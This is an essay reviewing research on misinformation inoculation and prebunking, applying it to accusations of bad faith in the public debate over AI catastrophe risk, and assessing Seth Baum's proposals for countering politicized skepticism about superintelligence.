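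Suppose a reader believes eight out of ten true headlines and four out of ten false ones. After a lesson on manipulation, she believes six of the true ones and two of the false ones. She has become more doubtful of true and false headlines alike and is no better at telling them apart, though the lesson may look like a success because she falls for fewer false ones.

People already lean toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people recognized false news as false more reliably than true news as true. Most people also see more true news than false, so a lesson that only adds doubt would probably leave them worse informed (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025, *Re-examining the bad news game*).

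Two large reanalyses conflict on whether inoculating people against misinformation makes them more suspicious without improving their judgment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that people became readier to call things false but no better at telling the difference. Paying people for correct answers did improve their judgment.

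The second analysis also covered methods such as media literacy training, so the two analyses may partly describe different kinds of training. Researchers on both sides also have earlier work to defend. Stephan Lewandowsky, one of Simchon's coauthors, helped run the climate experiments, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had already published a critical reanalysis of the games.

Seabrooke and colleagues tested one of those games, *Bad News*, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found that the game clearly improved judgment. But everyone in that study saw the same set of headlines before playing and a second set afterward, which may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues reversed the order for about half of their 150 Indian participants. Playing the game made no significant difference to judgment or general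 suspicion, though a study of that size could miss a small effect.

Even a good lesson in spotting manipulation may not carry over to daily life. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that people who can recognize a trick when a researcher asks about it may not notice it on their own.

The newest experiment is somewhat reassuring about distrust. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, divided 749 American adults into five groups. One group learned about common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and read a reminder that using one does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale.

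The gap between the group's ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than among people who had learned nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. On unfamiliar topics the gap was 0.42 points wider, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.80. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups.

The reminder may have mattered, but the evidence for that comes from a test on an AI model. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the lesson without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. Adding the reminder reversed the drop. People who took the lesson without the reminder showed no such drop in belief in true claims.

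Lessons about persuasion also differ from lessons about who pays a speaker. *Bad News* lists "discrediting opponents" among the tricks players should learn to recognize. Someone who learned that lesson might be suspicious of anyone who calls an AI skeptic a merchant of doubt.

### The missing experiment on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have shown people a skeptic's argument about AI catastrophe, told some of them about the skeptic's financial ties, and measured what they then believed. The experiments in Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* used headlines about catastrophe, present harms and benefits, but apparently none that attacked anyone's motives. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a book talk at Harvard in March. The survey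 had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the talk from other influences, and it did not test the effect of accusations against speakers.

One experiment did attack the credibility of an AI system. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Messages portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive.

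No one has measured how the charge affects listeners in the AI risk debate, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from these experiments. Listeners hear both camps accused of serving the industry, and many of the best-known speakers on both sides have worked for AI companies. If each accusation works as it did on the foot powder claim, listeners will trust both sides less. They can't reject both "catastrophe is likely" and "catastrophe is unlikely" as false, so they may stop listening to experts and rely on a hunch or on their political party. The most likely result therefore seems to be general distrust, which would leave people no better at judging the risk.

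The climate experiments give some reason to doubt this, because readers lost trust only in the contrarians. But those readers saw only one side accused.

It is also unclear what people who trust no one on AI would want from governments. They might be content to wait for proof, as many smokers were, or they might demand strict rules because they don't trust the companies.

The charge would also be irrelevant to many people who reject warnings about extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given in 36 percent of cases, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. Proving that a famous skeptic had taken company money would not address that reason.

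An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could show people an argument from either a skeptic or someone who warns of catastrophe, and randomly add a plain disclosure of the speaker's ties, an accusation of bad faith, an answer to the argument, or nothing. They would need to include some claims already known to be true or false, such as whether any company is trying to build human-level AI, to measure how well people judge the claims as well as how much they distrust the speaker.

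### Baum's remedies

Most of Seth Baum's suggestions for reducing politicized skepticism do not involve accusing anyone. He urged researchers to work toward a consensus about superintelligence and then publicize it. Cook and colleagues' results support publicizing a consensus, since the 97 percent figure had a much larger effect than the tobacco story, but no such figure exists for AI catastrophe. In a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum proposed starting with easy points, such as that several groups were trying to build artificial general intelligence.

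He also wanted journalists to stop staging debates about settled facts and cover open questions, such as how far governments should regulate AI. The mock climate article shows the harm false balance can do. But experts do disagree about the probability of extinction, so an article that quotes both sides on it is accurate.

Baum also suggested affirming what people care about before giving them unwelcome information. He drew on research showing that people are more open to threatening facts after they recall how they live up to their own values. For example, one might tell AI researchers that their work is important and then explain why superintelligence could still be dangerous. He recommended the same approach toward people who fear catastrophe. An accusation of corruption attacks people's values instead of affirming them. Barnes and colleagues measured the effect of such accusations only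 on bystanders, so their results are not evidence that an accusation would persuade the accused or those who work with them.

Baum also recommended inoculation. He thought a warning could explain why a claim is false and also why people spread it, for instance to avoid regulation. Explaining motives is closer to the charge, but the experiments give more support to explaining why a claim is false. Cook and colleagues protected readers from the petition without discussing its organizers' motives, whereas an allegation about motives can also turn people against sound research. According to PsyPost, a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk conspiracy theories, covering about 28,000 people, found that checking specific claims tended to work better than encouraging general skepticism. Some of the attempts seemed to strengthen the beliefs they were meant to correct.

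For companies, Baum suggested early persuasion and pressure from employees. His example was Google, whose staff successfully opposed its work on a military AI project in 2018. More recently, OpenAI employees pressed Greg Brockman over his super PAC donations. No experiment has tested this approach, but it puts pressure on the people who control the money.

Baum's one proposal that singles people out was to damage the reputations of prominent people who spread false claims. Steven Pinker had written in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, but the survey of such projects that Baum relied on included one at Pinker's university. Baum suggested spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI."

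That is harsh, but it accuses Pinker of an error that anyone can check, not of selling his opinion. Baum cited an experiment in which researchers sent American state legislators letters about the political damage of being caught in a falsehood by fact-checkers. Legislators who got the letters made fewer false statements. Baum also warned that criticizing people who may one day build superintelligence could make them less willing to listen to advice about safety, and that a professional contrarian might enjoy the attention.
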